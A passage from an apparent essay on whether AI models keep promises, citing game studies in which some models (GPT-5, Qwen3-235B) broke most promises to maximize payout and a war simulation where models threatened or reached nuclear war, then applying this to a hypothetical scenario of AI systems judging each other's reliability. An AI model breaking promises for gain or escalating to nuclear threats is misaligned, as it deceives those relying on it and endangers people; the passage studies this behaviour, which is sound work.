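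Some results are encouraging. Models of similar ability differ in how often they break promises, so intelligence alone doesn't explain the behavior. In the public-goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 broke far fewer promises than GPT-5, even though all three were told to maximize their payout and could easily have seen that contributing nothing paid best. The differences presumably come from how the companies trained them. In Payne's simulation, Claude Sonnet 4 threatened nuclear attack in most of its games but never launched an all-out nuclear war, even when it was losing and time was short. Payne thinks it learned this limit in training, since the other two models both reached all-out nuclear war (GPT-5.2 only through accidents). If training can set a limit that holds under that much pressure, it might also be able to make models keep their promises.

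Other results are less encouraging. In the public-goods game, Qwen3-30B kept every promise, while the much larger Qwen3-235B, from the same company, broke 83% of its promises. The smaller model's record may have little to do with honesty. In the game where a group's reward depends on the lowest effort any member makes, it kept its promise in about 80% of its decisions even though it could have gained by breaking it without hurting anyone. It seems to have often missed this opportunity. An AI that keeps promises because it hasn't noticed what it could gain by breaking them will break more of them as it gets better at noticing.

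The pattern isn't consistent across companies. OpenAI's smallest model in the study, GPT-5-nano, broke fewer promises than the two larger ones, but GPT-5-mini broke slightly more than the full GPT-5. A comparison of three models of different sizes is also weak evidence about what would happen to a single line of AIs over many generations, and all three are far below Safer-4's level.

For better evidence, DeepCent-2 could ask to see how OpenBrain's earlier, less capable versions of Safer-4 behaved in the same promise game with the same instructions. If each version kept fewer promises than the one before, DeepCent-2 should expect Safer-∞ to be less reliable than Safer-4. If the rate held steady while the models became much better at spotting chances to cheat, DeepCent-2 would have some reason to think that their honesty didn't depend on missing those chances.
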